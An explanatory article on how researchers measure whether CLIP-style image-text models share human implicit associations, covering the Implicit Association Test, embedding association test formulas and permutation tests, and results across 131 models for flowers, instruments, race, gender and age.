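# Do CLIP-style models copy human implicit associations from their training data? How agreement is measured and what it shows

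## What are CLIP-style models, and what are human implicit associations?

CLIP-style models are neural networks that represent images and text in one shared space, so that a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence. CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, a method that OpenAI published in 2021 and other developers have since applied to their own data. In the shared space, flowers usually lie closer to pleasant words and pictures than insects do. In many models, the names or photographs of one group of people also lie closer to pleasant words and pictures than those of another group.

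Psychologists have found similar differences in people, mostly with a timed sorting task called the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 tests on each of 131 CLIP-style models. In 78.86% of the 3,406 results, the difference ran in the same direction as in people. This agreement alone does not show whether the models copied that direction from their training data, which depends partly on how they learn and partly on what the IAT measures.

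### How a CLIP-style model learns

A CLIP-style model has two encoders. One turns an image into a long list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding, and you can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows, called their cosine similarity, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers use it to measure how closely the model associates two things.

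CLIP-style models are trained on images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. OpenAI used 400 million such pairs for its first CLIP models, and the datasets in Ghate and colleagues' comparison range from 12 million to 5 billion pairs.

The model trains on one batch of image-caption pairs at a time. Suppose a batch holds photographs of tulips, a wasp, a piano and a bus, each with its caption. The encoders produce an embedding for each image and each caption, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Four of these sixteen values belong to true pairs and twelve to false ones. The program then adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the four values relative to the twelve. The training is called "contrastive" because it contrasts true pairs with false ones. In OpenAI's version, each image works like a multiple-choice question with all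 the captions in the batch as possible answers, and each caption works the same way with the images. The penalty grows as the probability assigned to the right answer shrinks. Real batches hold thousands of pairs, so nearly all the comparisons are between an image and a caption that belongs to another image.

The training procedure does not explicitly involve pleasantness or groups of people, so any association with pleasantness most likely comes from the captions. When people post pictures of tulips with words like "lovely", training pulls the embeddings of tulip pictures towards those of texts that contain "lovely", and so towards those of other texts with a similar meaning. People describe pictures of wasp nests with different words. This mechanism is plausible, and researchers can test it against counts of actual captions.

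The shared space has many uses. In zero-shot classification, a program sorts images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. It embeds a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a tulip", and assigns each image to the nearest text. Image search similarly finds the images nearest to the user's query. Ghate and colleagues note that the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion also contain CLIP components. Many chat models that accept pictures use a CLIP-style image encoder, and another network passes its output to the language model. Developers also use CLIP-style models to choose training data for later ones. The LAION-5B team, for example, used one of OpenAI's original models to discard every pair whose image and caption were too far apart in the shared space. An association in the encoder can therefore spread to other systems and datasets, though whether it does harm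 there is a separate question.

### Valence and the Implicit Association Test

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is, and researchers measure it by asking people for ratings. The ratings for OASIS, a collection of 900 colour photographs, came from a pool of 822 participants. The photographs rated most pleasant mainly show lakes, dogs, babies and rainbows, and the least pleasant include fires, war scenes, rubbish dumps and dead bodies. Similar ratings exist for thousands of English words. Valence is useful for comparing people with models because it applies to almost anything and because psychologists regard it as a basic component of attitudes, including those towards social groups.

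The IAT infers such associations from speed. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced it with an experiment on flowers and insects. Thirty-two psychology students at the University of Washington sat at a keyboard with one forefinger on a left key and the other on a right key. Words appeared one at a time in the middle of the screen, and the student sorted each as fast as possible. The task had five steps, here in one of the orders that the experimenters used:

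| Step | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flower (rose, tulip) | insect (wasp, horsefly) |
| 2 | pleasant (happy, peace) | unpleasant (rotten, ugly) |
| 3 | flower or pleasant | insect or unpleasant |
| 4 | insect | flower |
| 5 | insect or pleasant | flower or unpleasant |

Only steps 3 and 5 count towards the result. In both, names of flowers or insects alternate with pleasant or unpleasant words, so the student has to keep two sorting rules in mind with only two keys. Someone who associates flowers with pleasantness can almost treat step 3 as a single rule, with nice things on the left and nasty things on the right. The students did step 3 about as fast as the simple sorting in steps 1 and 2. They were considerably slower in step 5, where insects shared a key with the pleasant words and that single rule didn't work.

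To measure this, Greenwald and colleagues dropped the first two responses of each block of 50, and counted times under 300 milliseconds as 300 and times over 3,000 as 3,000. They then subtracted each student's average time in the easy pairing from the average in the hard one. The mean gap was 167 milliseconds for flowers and insects, and 186 for musical instruments and weapons, which the same students sorted in a second test. The effect size d is the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across students. They computed it on the logarithms of the response times, which reduces the influence of very slow answers, and got 1.35 for flowers over insects and 1.66 for instruments over weapons. By the usual convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large.

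Even in these robust results, the order of the pairings changed the size of the gap, though not its direction. Students who did the easy pairing first showed an average gap of 223 milliseconds, compared with 129 milliseconds for those who started with the hard one.

### The human figures, and where they come from

Ghate and colleagues list five human effect sizes beside their model results. Besides the two above, these are 1.17 for race, 1.42 for age, and a range of 0.02 to 0.44 for gender. They credit the gender range to a book chapter, Baron, Schmader and colleagues (2014), in *The gendered self-concept*, and the other four to the 1998 paper. Two of these citations are wrong. The age figure appears in Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald (2002), *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site*, and the gender range matches results in Dunham, Baron and Banaji (2016),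 *The development of implicit gender attitudes*.

| Comparison (pleasanter side first) | Listed figure | Actual origin | Participants and material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.35 | Greenwald and colleagues | 32 students; words |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.66 | Greenwald and colleagues | the same 32 students; words |
| White, Black Americans | 1.17 | Greenwald and colleagues, apparently an average | 26 White students; first names |
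| Young, old | 1.42 | Nosek and colleagues | 42,641 tests on a public website; first names |
| Women, men | 0.02 to 0.44 | Dunham and colleagues, on another scale | 53 men and 57 women; photographs of children |

The race figure of 1.17 does not appear in the 1998 paper. Greenwald and colleagues report 1.30 for a version with male names and 1.03 for one with female names. These average 1.165, although the paper's own discussion gives a mean of 1.13. This small discrepancy matters less than the fact that all 26 participants were White. On the public website, where visitors were self-selected but far more numerous, Nosek and colleagues found smaller effects of 0.71 for a version with faces and 0.88 for one with names. In the version with faces, the effect in favour of White faces was 0.83 among White visitors and only 0.16 among Black visitors. When the researchers kept only people who had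 taken no more than one test, and one result per internet address, the small effect among Black visitors reversed. The "human" association for race is therefore an average over a mostly White population of test-takers, and it is much weaker or absent in part of that population.

The 1998 paper does not include a test for age. The figure of 1.42 comes from the version of the website's age test that used first names. The effect was 0.99 in the version that used faces, which would be the better comparison for a model that receives photographs.

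The gender figures need the most correction. Baron and colleagues describe the relevant study, which was then unpublished, but don't give these effect sizes. In the published version, adult women preferred their own gender with a score of 0.44, while adult men scored −0.02 for theirs. As preferences for women, the two scores are 0.44 and 0.02, which is evidently the listed range. The men's score did not differ reliably from zero.

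These are also D scores, a later measure that builds on the scoring method in Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*. A D score divides a person's time difference by the spread of that person's response times, whereas the other four figures divide the average difference by the spread between people. Dividing the mean D scores by their standard deviations makes them roughly comparable with the other figures, and gives about 1.2 for women and 0.1 for men. The listed range therefore makes the gender association look weak throughout, although the underlying data show a strong association in women and almost none in men.

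These human effect sizes can't serve as targets for a model. Ghate and colleagues warn that human and model magnitudes are not directly comparable, because the two kinds of test differ in robustness and in dependence on context. The effect sizes are also calculated differently. A human d of 1.35 is large because nearly everyone has a gap in the same direction and of a similar size. An embedding association test (EAT) divides by the spread between stimuli within one model, so its effect size would be large if nearly every flower lay closer to the pleasant items than nearly every insect did. The direction of an association can still be compared between people and models, and the 78.86% figure is based on direction.

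### A person's attitude, or a person's surroundings?

Psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures. Its inventors designed it to detect attitudes that people cannot or will not report. In the race experiment, 19 of the 26 White students favoured Black people or neither group in their questionnaire answers, but 18 of those 19 sorted faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words. If the inventors are right, the test detected something about these students that the questionnaire did not.

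Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, summarise another interpretation that has gained ground over the past decade. In this view, people unintentionally learn which things occur together in their surroundings, and the IAT picks up those regularities whatever the person believes. The website data fit this view fairly well. Black visitors reported a strong preference for Black people, with an effect size of 0.80, but showed at most a slight preference either way on the IAT. Exposure to a culture that favours White people could weaken this preference on the IAT.

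The 1998 data are consistent with both readings. In another of the original experiments, Korean American and Japanese American students each favoured surnames from their own group. The preference was stronger among students who had more relatives and friends in the group and knew more of its language. Either loyalty or exposure could explain this. Greenwald and colleagues also considered whether familiarity with the names might explain the race result. They argued that familiarity could not explain the whole pattern, because the insect and weapon words in their first experiment were more common in English than the flower and instrument words.

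Some critics reject the idea of a hidden attitude. According to Replication Index, a blog critical of the test, much of the variation in IAT scores is measurement error, and after correcting for that error, scores on the race test agree closely with what people say about themselves. Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues are less critical in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*. They cite good internal consistency (the parts of a single test agree with one another) but concede that the same person's scores on two occasions agree less well than one would like.

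Noise in individual IAT scores is not a serious problem for comparisons with models, because these use averages over many people, and random error largely cancels in an average. It matters more whether the IAT measures people's personal attitudes or the regularities in what they encounter. If it measures those regularities, agreement with a model is unsurprising, since a network trained on millions of captions has learned in a loosely similar way. If it measures personal attitudes, the human and model results are different kinds of thing that happen to point in the same direction, and their agreement needs some other explanation. Whether IAT scores predict behavior is a separate dispute.

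### Resembling people and resembling the data

The claim that CLIP-style models copy human associations from their training data has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that the models' associations resemble people's, so that flowers, instruments, White people, young people and women are closer to pleasantness in the models, as they are in the average IAT result. To check this, researchers need human and model results for the same comparisons. The second is that the models' associations resemble those in their training data, so that the things closest to pleasantness in a model are those its captions describe in pleasant terms. Researchers cannot check this with IAT results and need the captions themselves.

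Some studies compare a model's biases directly with people's responses, while others check only whether they resemble biases already known in people. Porshnev and colleagues observe that the 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, which adapted the IAT to word embeddings, found biases in language models that resembled known human ones but never linked the models' results to the responses of actual participants. Porshnev and colleagues made that link for one test, on gender and careers, by comparing 25 language models with response times from more than 800,000 people. The count by Ghate and colleagues is of the second kind, because it records whether a model's effect has the sign fixed beforehand from earlier research.

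A model could agree with people even if the wording of its captions had little influence. An image encoder might place flowers near pleasant pictures because both tend to be bright and colourful, and a brown beetle near fires and rubbish dumps because they are similar in colour. A model could also learn the associations in its captions and still disagree with people. Families who post photographs of grandparents tend to write kind things under them, whereas visitors to the IAT website were quicker to pair old people's names with bad words. To show copying, a study would have to find the association in both the captions and the model, and then show that models trained on different captions differ accordingly.

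## How is an association measured inside a model?

A model has no response times, so researchers measure its associations with cosine similarity instead. Like the IAT, an embedding association test uses two target sets, such as flowers and insects, and two attribute sets, usually pleasant and unpleasant things. It produces an effect size d, and researchers use the sign of d to judge whether the model agrees with people.

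### From similarities to an effect size

The standard formulas come from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They call the target sets X and Y and the attribute sets A and B. The first formula gives the association of a single target w:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

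If A holds the pleasant items and B the unpleasant ones, s is positive when w lies closer on average to the pleasant items. The second formula compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The numerator is the average s of the flowers minus the average s of the insects. The denominator is the standard deviation of s across all the targets, so d gives the difference in standard deviations.

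Here is a small example with invented numbers, for two pictures of flowers and two of insects:

| Target | Mean similarity to pleasant items | Mean similarity to unpleasant items | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Tulip | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Wasp | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Moth | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The flowers average 0.05 and the insects 0, so the gap is 0.05. The four associations differ from their mean of 0.025 by 0.035, 0.015, 0.035 and 0.015. Squaring these differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0269. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.05 ÷ 0.0269, or 1.86.

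That calculation uses the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation divides the sum of squares by one less than the number of targets, here three instead of four, because small samples tend to understate the true spread. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.0311 and lowers d to 1.61. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the sample version in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, and report in their supplementary materials that Caliskan and colleagues did too. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, the two versions differ by 1%, and the choice never affects the sign of d.

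Swapping the target sets reverses the sign of d. With insects as X and flowers as Y, the same four pictures give −1.86. Researchers therefore decide in advance which sign counts as human-like, here called the reference direction. Ghate and colleagues put flowers, instruments, European Americans, young people and women first, so the reference direction is always positive.

### Why a small gap can give a large d

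A gap of 0.05 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, yet the effect size, d = 1.86, is more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. It is that large because the two flowers have similar values, and so do the two insects. If the flowers had values of 0.15 and −0.05 and the insects 0.10 and −0.10, the gap would still be 0.05, but d would fall to 0.49. If all four original values were ten times smaller, d would stay at 1.86, but the gap would be only 0.005. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are in absolute terms.

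Unlike the effect size of an IAT, d also has a maximum. When the sets are of equal size, the population variance of all the targets is the square of half the gap plus the average variance within the sets, which in the example is 0.025² + 0.01². If there were no variation within the sets, the standard deviation would be half the gap and d would be 2. Any variation within them lowers d. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that d always lies between −2 and 2. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum is lower, at 1.73 for four targets and 1.98 for fifty.

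A test with one target per set has no variation inside the sets, so its d is always 2 or −2. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, show this by comparing "dog" and "cat" on "womanly" and "manly". The gap was only 0.001, but d was 2.0. This is one of their two reasons for concluding that the test systematically overestimates bias. A serious test would use more than two words, and with 25 varied targets in a set, d will seldom come close to 2 or −2. But d ignores the absolute size of the gap however many targets there are.

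Dividing by the spread is still useful because researchers who compare 131 models need a common scale. Schröder and colleagues show that the largest possible value of s depends on where a model places the attribute items, so a gap of 0.05 could be large in one model and small in another. The same paper also identifies a drawback. If one flower and one insect were associated with the pleasant items, and the other flower and insect equally strongly with the unpleasant ones, the averages would cancel and d would be 0, although none of the four targets is neutral. If all targets had exactly the same association, the standard deviation would be 0 and d would be undefined.

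### The permutation test

Two sets of pictures will nearly always show some gap, even if the labels "flower" and "insect" have nothing to do with it. The permutation test pools all the pictures, divides them into two new sets of the original size in every possible way, and computes the gap each time. The p-value is the share of these groupings whose gap is at least as large as the observed one, which estimates how often arbitrary grouping would produce such a gap.

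Four pictures allow six groupings. In the example their gaps are 0.05, 0.02, 0, 0, −0.02 and −0.05. Only the true grouping reaches 0.05, so p is one in six, or 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. No other set of four pictures could do better, because the true grouping always counts as one of the six. A test with few targets can therefore combine a huge d with an unimpressive p-value:

| Targets per set | Possible groupings | Smallest possible p |
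|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |
| 25 | about 126 trillion | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The sets in the 2017 paper held between 6 and 32 words, enough for a small p-value but often too many for a computer to try every grouping. Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 groupings at random, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value off its tail, which let them report values as low as 10⁻⁸. May and colleagues found that their data did not always follow a normal curve, so they counted groupings directly. They tried every grouping if there were 100,000 or fewer. Otherwise they drew 99,999 at random and added one that counted as a match, so the p-value could not fall below 10⁻⁵.

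May and colleagues also changed which groupings count, which matters in small tests. The original formula counts only groupings with a larger gap than the real one, while theirs also counts ties, including the real grouping itself. In the four-picture example no grouping has a larger gap, so the original formula would give a p-value of 0 instead of 0.17. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the original formula when they compared "door" with "curtain" on single pairs of gendered words, and they presented the resulting p-values of 0 as evidence that anyone can contrive a highly significant bias. Two words allow only two groupings, so the later formula would have given 0.5. This part of their criticism therefore applies only to the original formula.

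The test is one-sided, so a model that clearly placed insects closer to pleasantness would get a p-value near 1, and a reader who looked only for small p-values would miss that association. The 78.86% figure does not depend on significance, because Ghate and colleagues counted every d above zero as agreement.

### From words to sentences, images and video

The first version of the test, from 2017, is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan and colleagues applied it mainly to GloVe, a method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The GloVe model they used was trained on 840 billion words and word-like units of web text, and its results matched the direction of the human results for every IAT they tried. Some African American names in the original race IAT were too rare in that text to use, so the researchers dropped them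 and removed the same number of European American names at random to keep the sets equal.

Newer language models embed whole sentences and represent a word differently depending on the words around it. For these models, May and colleagues developed the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into several sentences that add as little meaning as possible. European American names appear in sentences such as "This is Adam." and "Adam is here.", African American names in "This is Alonzo." and "Alonzo is here.", and attributes in "This is a caress." or "This is an abuse." The formulas stay the same, with sentences in place of words. SEAT counts eight sentences about Adam as eight targets even though they are not independent, so the permutation test overstates the strength of the evidence.

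In 2021 Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan extended the method to images with the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), in which each target or attribute is a single image. Unlike the word "tulip", a photograph of a tulip includes details such as background and lighting, which the encoder also represents.

With CLIP-style models, a researcher can also compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a photograph and a sentence, so pictures can serve as targets and text as attributes, or the reverse. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists other tests derived from WEAT, including one for speech. All of these tests rely on cosine similarity, so they are all vulnerable to anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a few directions.

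The newest work measures associations in generated video. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora and Reveals Challenges*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Sora produce 30 five-second clips for each target and attribute set. Most prompts for people asked for a face on a grey background. The researchers took a frame every quarter of a second, embedded the 20 frames with a CLIP image encoder, and averaged them into one embedding per clip. They then applied the usual formulas and called the method the Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT). The effect size was 1.54 for flowers over insects, 1.13 for European Americans over African Americans and 1.07 for women over men.

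The race and gender figures are hard to attribute to Sora alone, because they were measured with a CLIP model. If that model places faces of Black people nearer to unpleasant scenes, d will be positive even when Sora's clips of Black and White people are equally pleasant to watch. Sun and colleagues checked their method against human judgement. Across ten categories of OASIS pictures, their scores for the corresponding videos correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings, and human annotators agreed with the direction of the significant results for occupations and awards. These checks support the method in general, but they don't show how much of the race and gender results comes from Sora and how much from CLIP.

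### The four modality settings

A modality setting specifies which of the targets and attributes are images and which are text. Ghate and colleagues used all four combinations:

| Setting | Tests | Example of targets | Example of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Image | 5 | photographs of flowers and of insects | photographs of lakes and of fires |
| All Text | 8 | sentences with the names Adam and Alonzo | "This is the word happy" and "This is the word toxic" |
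| Image as Target | 5 | photographs of young and of old people | "This is the word joyful" and "This is the word pain" |
| Text as Target | 8 | sentences about instruments and about weapons | photographs of rainbows and of rubbish dumps |

Each setting covers flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, race, gender and age. The settings with text targets have three more tests because race appears in three versions (two lists of names and one of group terms) and gender in two (names and terms).

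Ghate and colleagues used the same attributes in every test: the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant pictures from OASIS, and the 25 words or phrases at each end of a rated list of English vocabulary. They put each word or phrase into six neutral sentences, making 150 sentences per set. Choosing by rating ensures a strong contrast in valence, but it does not exclude other content. Two of the unpleasant pictures show Ku Klux Klan rallies and two of the pleasant ones show babies, which could influence the tests on race and age for reasons other than valence.

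Training also affects the settings differently, because it compares images with captions but never one image with another or one caption with another. Image as Target and Text as Target therefore use the kind of similarity that training adjusts directly. All Image and All Text use similarities that training shapes only indirectly, through how it matches images with captions. The same model can thus show different associations for the same two groups in different settings, even when the calculations are correct.

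### One group at a time

Because d compares two groups, it cannot show either group's association on its own. In the worked example, the insects have an average association of exactly 0, so the large effect comes entirely from the flowers. It would be wrong to conclude that the model associates insects with unpleasantness.

For single targets, Caliskan and colleagues already had a formula that is now usually called the Single-Category Embedding Association Test (SC-EAT). It divides s(w, A, B) by the standard deviation of the cosines between w and all the attribute items. If the standard deviation is 0.04 for both the rose and the wasp, the rose scores 0.06 ÷ 0.04 = 1.5 and the wasp −0.25. This means the rose is much closer to the pleasant items, while the wasp is almost neutral. The formula is useful when a target has no natural opposite. They used it in 2017 to compare the gender associations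 of 50 occupations with the share of women working in each.

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, combine both kinds of measurement in a Multilevel Embedding Association Test. It reports the ordinary d, then an effect size for each target set on its own, and finally the means and standard deviations of the four underlying sets of similarities: X with A, X with B, Y with A and Y with B. With invented numbers again, these four means show how much a single d can hide:

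| | X to pleasant | X to unpleasant | Y to pleasant | Y to unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Second model | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the first model, both sets lie closer to the pleasant items, X by 0.08 and Y by 0.03. In the second, both lie closer to the unpleasant items, X by 0.03 and Y by 0.08. The gap between X and Y is 0.05 in both models. If each set again has two targets, one 0.01 above the set's average and one 0.01 below it, the effect size d is also the same, at 1.86.

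The effect size d alone doesn't show whether each group is closer to the pleasant or the unpleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues, for example, report a d of 1.21 in GloVe for the stronger association of young people's names with pleasantness, compared with old people's names. Both sets of names could be closer to the pleasant words, both could be closer to the unpleasant words, or they could fall on opposite sides. If both were closer to the unpleasant words, it would be misleading to say that GloVe associates young people with pleasantness, because their names would only lean less towards unpleasantness than old people's names do.

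A single group's position should also be interpreted cautiously because it depends heavily on the attribute items. The most unpleasant pictures in OASIS include injuries, dead bodies and a scary face, while many of the most pleasant are landscapes. A portrait of anyone might therefore lie closer to the unpleasant set simply because both show people. An advantage of comparing two groups is that a shift affecting both equally cancels out when one group's position is subtracted from the other's to calculate d.

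Like d, the IAT gives only a relative measure. A student who sorts faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words may like flowers, dislike insects or both, and the difference in speed does not show which. The human results therefore cannot be compared with ML-EAT's separate scores, only with the relative position of the two groups in the model.

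## How often do CLIP-style models agree with people?

Ghate and colleagues obtained 3,406 effect sizes, of which 2,686 (78.86%) were above zero. Any effect size above zero counted as agreement with people, however small it was, so random signs would give agreement about half the time. The associations were strong and consistent for flowers and musical instruments. They were much weaker for groups of people, and their direction could depend on whether a model received photographs of those people or text about them.

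### The models and the stimuli

The 131 models include the original nine from OpenAI and 29 that Mehdi Cherti and colleagues released in 2023, trained on English-language parts of LAION-5B. The other 93 come from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection, as of August 2024. Because some of Cherti's models also appear in OpenCLIP under other labels, Ghate and colleagues dropped any OpenCLIP model whose effect sizes exactly matched those of one of Cherti's. The smallest model has 102 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest has 5 billion. Earlier studies of bias in CLIP models covered at most nine models.

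The models were trained on 26 datasets, with an average of about five models per dataset. Models trained on the same pictures and captions probably show associations in the same direction on many tests. The 3,406 results therefore carry less information than 3,406 independent trials would.

Most of the target pictures come from *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021), which introduced the image version of the test. Where an IAT already used pictures, Steed and Caliskan took those, which gave six photographs per group for race and six for age. Where an IAT used words, they looked for about five pictures of each word in a standard research collection or through Google Image Search, and preferred objects and people against a plain background. Their set had no musical instruments, so Ghate and colleagues chose new pictures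 for those. The target sentences come from May and colleagues' sentence test, with added lists of men's and women's names and terms.

Ghate and colleagues replaced the older pleasant and unpleasant attribute items with the OASIS pictures and words from the NRC-VAD lexicon, a list of about 20,000 English words that people have rated for valence. The variance of the effect sizes fell from 0.62 to 0.59 overall, and by about a third in the All Text setting. The new items also raised the share of results with a d of at least 0.2 by about two percentage points, and the researchers cite this better match with human stereotypes as an advantage. This reasoning is slightly circular in a study that measures agreement with people, but it probably matters little because the averages mostly had the same directions with the old items.

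### How the researchers chose the reference directions

Ghate and colleagues took the reference directions from stereotypes already documented in society. IAT results support their choices for flowers, instruments, race and age. For gender, they cite two earlier studies that found women closer to pleasantness than men. Both studies analysed word embeddings, so the "human-like" direction for gender came from other models. It fits women's IAT results, but men showed almost no preference either way.

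The paper also orders the two groups inconsistently, with women first in the text but men first in the list of stimuli. Under the list's order, a positive d would mean that men are closer to pleasantness. The list is probably wrong, because a positive d consistently favours women in the discussion of the results. Sun and colleagues, who used a CLIP encoder on generated videos, also found women closer to pleasantness. If the list were right, all 786 gender results would have the wrong sign in the count.

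### Strong agreement on objects, weak agreement on people

The averages differ greatly between the five comparisons:

| Comparison (reference direction first) | Tests | Results | Mean d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 4 | 524 | 1.341 | 0.446 |
| Instruments, weapons | 4 | 524 | 1.490 | 0.390 |
| Women, men | 6 | 786 | 0.361 | 0.463 |
| European Americans, African Americans | 8 | 1,048 | 0.248 | 0.552 |
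| Young, old | 4 | 524 | 0.007 | 0.743 |

Each standard deviation appears to cover all the results in its row, across models, tests and settings. Weighting the rows by their number of results gives an overall variance of 0.59, which matches the figure Ghate and colleagues report. Slightly more than half of that variance comes from differences between the five comparisons, so the choice of comparison matters more than all other factors combined, including the choice of model.

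The average result for flowers is three standard deviations above zero, and the average for instruments is nearly four, so negative results must be rare in both tests. For race, the average is less than half a standard deviation above zero, so many results must have the opposite sign from the human one. For age, the average is practically zero and the spread is the widest of all. The non-social tests therefore raise the pooled rate of agreement considerably.

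Ghate and colleagues suggest that the social tests vary more because social concepts are complex and differ between training datasets. Another, simpler reason may be that d cannot exceed 2, so a comparison that averages 1.5 has little room to vary upwards, while one that averages near zero can vary widely in both directions.

### Why the sizes are not comparable

The models' average d for flowers and insects, 1.341, is almost identical to the 1.35 that Greenwald and colleagues measured in their students. The sizes of human and model effects are not directly comparable, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the models have absorbed this association at its human strength.

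Steed and Caliskan add that an IAT measures individual people's associations, whereas an embedding association test measures one aggregate association that a model has learned from its whole training set. A researcher could also raise the effect size without changing the model, by choosing more uniform photographs of flowers.

Ranking the comparisons within each kind of test avoids part of this problem, and the rankings for models and people agree only partly. Ghate and colleagues write that flowers and instruments show the largest effects in the models "as with humans", but in their own list of human results, age ranks ahead of flowers, with an effect of 1.42. The version of the age test with faces gives a lower figure of 0.99, which is still large by the usual convention. In the models, the age effect averages out to about zero.

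### Where the direction reverses

Ghate and colleagues also averaged the results separately for each comparison in each modality setting, which gives 20 averages. Seventeen are positive. In this table a plus marks the human-like direction:

| Comparison | All Image | Image as Target | All Text | Text as Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | + | + | + | + |
| Instruments, weapons | + | + | + | + |
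| Women, men | + | + | + | + |
| European Americans, African Americans | + | − | + | + |
| Young, old | − | − | + | + |

All three exceptions involve photographs of people, for which only three of six averages agree with the human direction. Every average agrees when the targets are names or group terms. The overall count of 17 out of 20 is correct, but it is a poor guide to how a model treats photographs of people.

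The average for age is only 0.007 because two opposite tendencies cancel out. The models place young people's names closer to pleasantness than old people's names, but they place photographs of old people closer to it than photographs of young people. Ghate and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may represent many of the old people's names poorly because the names are rare, while a photograph conveys much more about a person's age than a name does. The two babies among the pleasant OASIS pictures might have favoured the young in the All Image setting, but the average there still favoured old people.

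The reversal for race is harder to explain. European American faces lie closer than African American faces to the pleasant pictures, but African American faces lie closer to the pleasant sentences. Both settings use the same target photographs and differ only in the attributes. The claim that the model associates White people with pleasantness is therefore incomplete, because the result depends on how the researcher represents pleasantness. The setting that uses sentences is also the one most like zero-shot classification.

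### Image models that never saw a caption

Steed and Caliskan had already applied the image test to two models that learned from pictures without labels or captions. iGPT learns to predict the next pixel of an image from the pixels before it. SimCLRv2 learns to recognise that two altered versions of a picture, for example one cropped and one blurred, come from the same original. Both learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images mostly from the photo site Flickr.

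The researchers adapted 15 tests, nearly all from existing IATs. Some concerned valence and others stereotypes, such as the association of men with careers and women with family. In eight of the 15, at least one of the two models showed an association in the human direction that was significant at p < 0.1, which is a lenient standard. Both models did so in only five tests. Under the rule that Ghate and colleagues later used, which ignores significance, 19 of the 30 results (63%) agree with people. This assumes that a modernised test of race and weapons, for which there is no human figure, has the same direction as the original. The rate isn't directly comparable with 78.86%, because the mix of tests is different.

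To check the method, Steed and Caliskan also shuffled the pictures from the flower test into random sets 1,000 times. Of the resulting tests, 10.3% gave a p-value below 0.1, close to the 10% expected by chance. The permutation test therefore seems to work as intended with these pictures, but it doesn't measure how well they represent their categories.

For race, that turned out to be important. These are the valence results that correspond to comparisons in the later study:

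| Comparison | Pictures per group | d in iGPT | d in SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Young, old | 6 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| European Americans, African Americans | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| White, Black people (new pictures) | 40 | 1.16 | not reported |
| Women, men (new pictures) | 40 | 0.39 | not reported |

The choice of photographs was evidently enough to change the sign of iGPT's association between race and pleasantness. With six photographs per group from the IAT, the model placed African Americans closer to pleasantness, but with 40 per group from Google Image Search, it placed White people closer by a wide margin. The first result was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of a real reversal. The larger set is not necessarily the better measure, because an image search can itself show groups in stereotyped ways.

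This affects how much we can conclude from the later reversals. If Ghate and colleagues used the same race and age photographs, as their description suggests, the image results for all 131 models depend on twelve portraits per comparison. A slight difference in expression or lighting between the two sets of six could shift many models in the same direction, and testing more models would not correct it. The portraits can't fully explain the race results, though, because the average changed sign when the same portraits were paired with different attributes.

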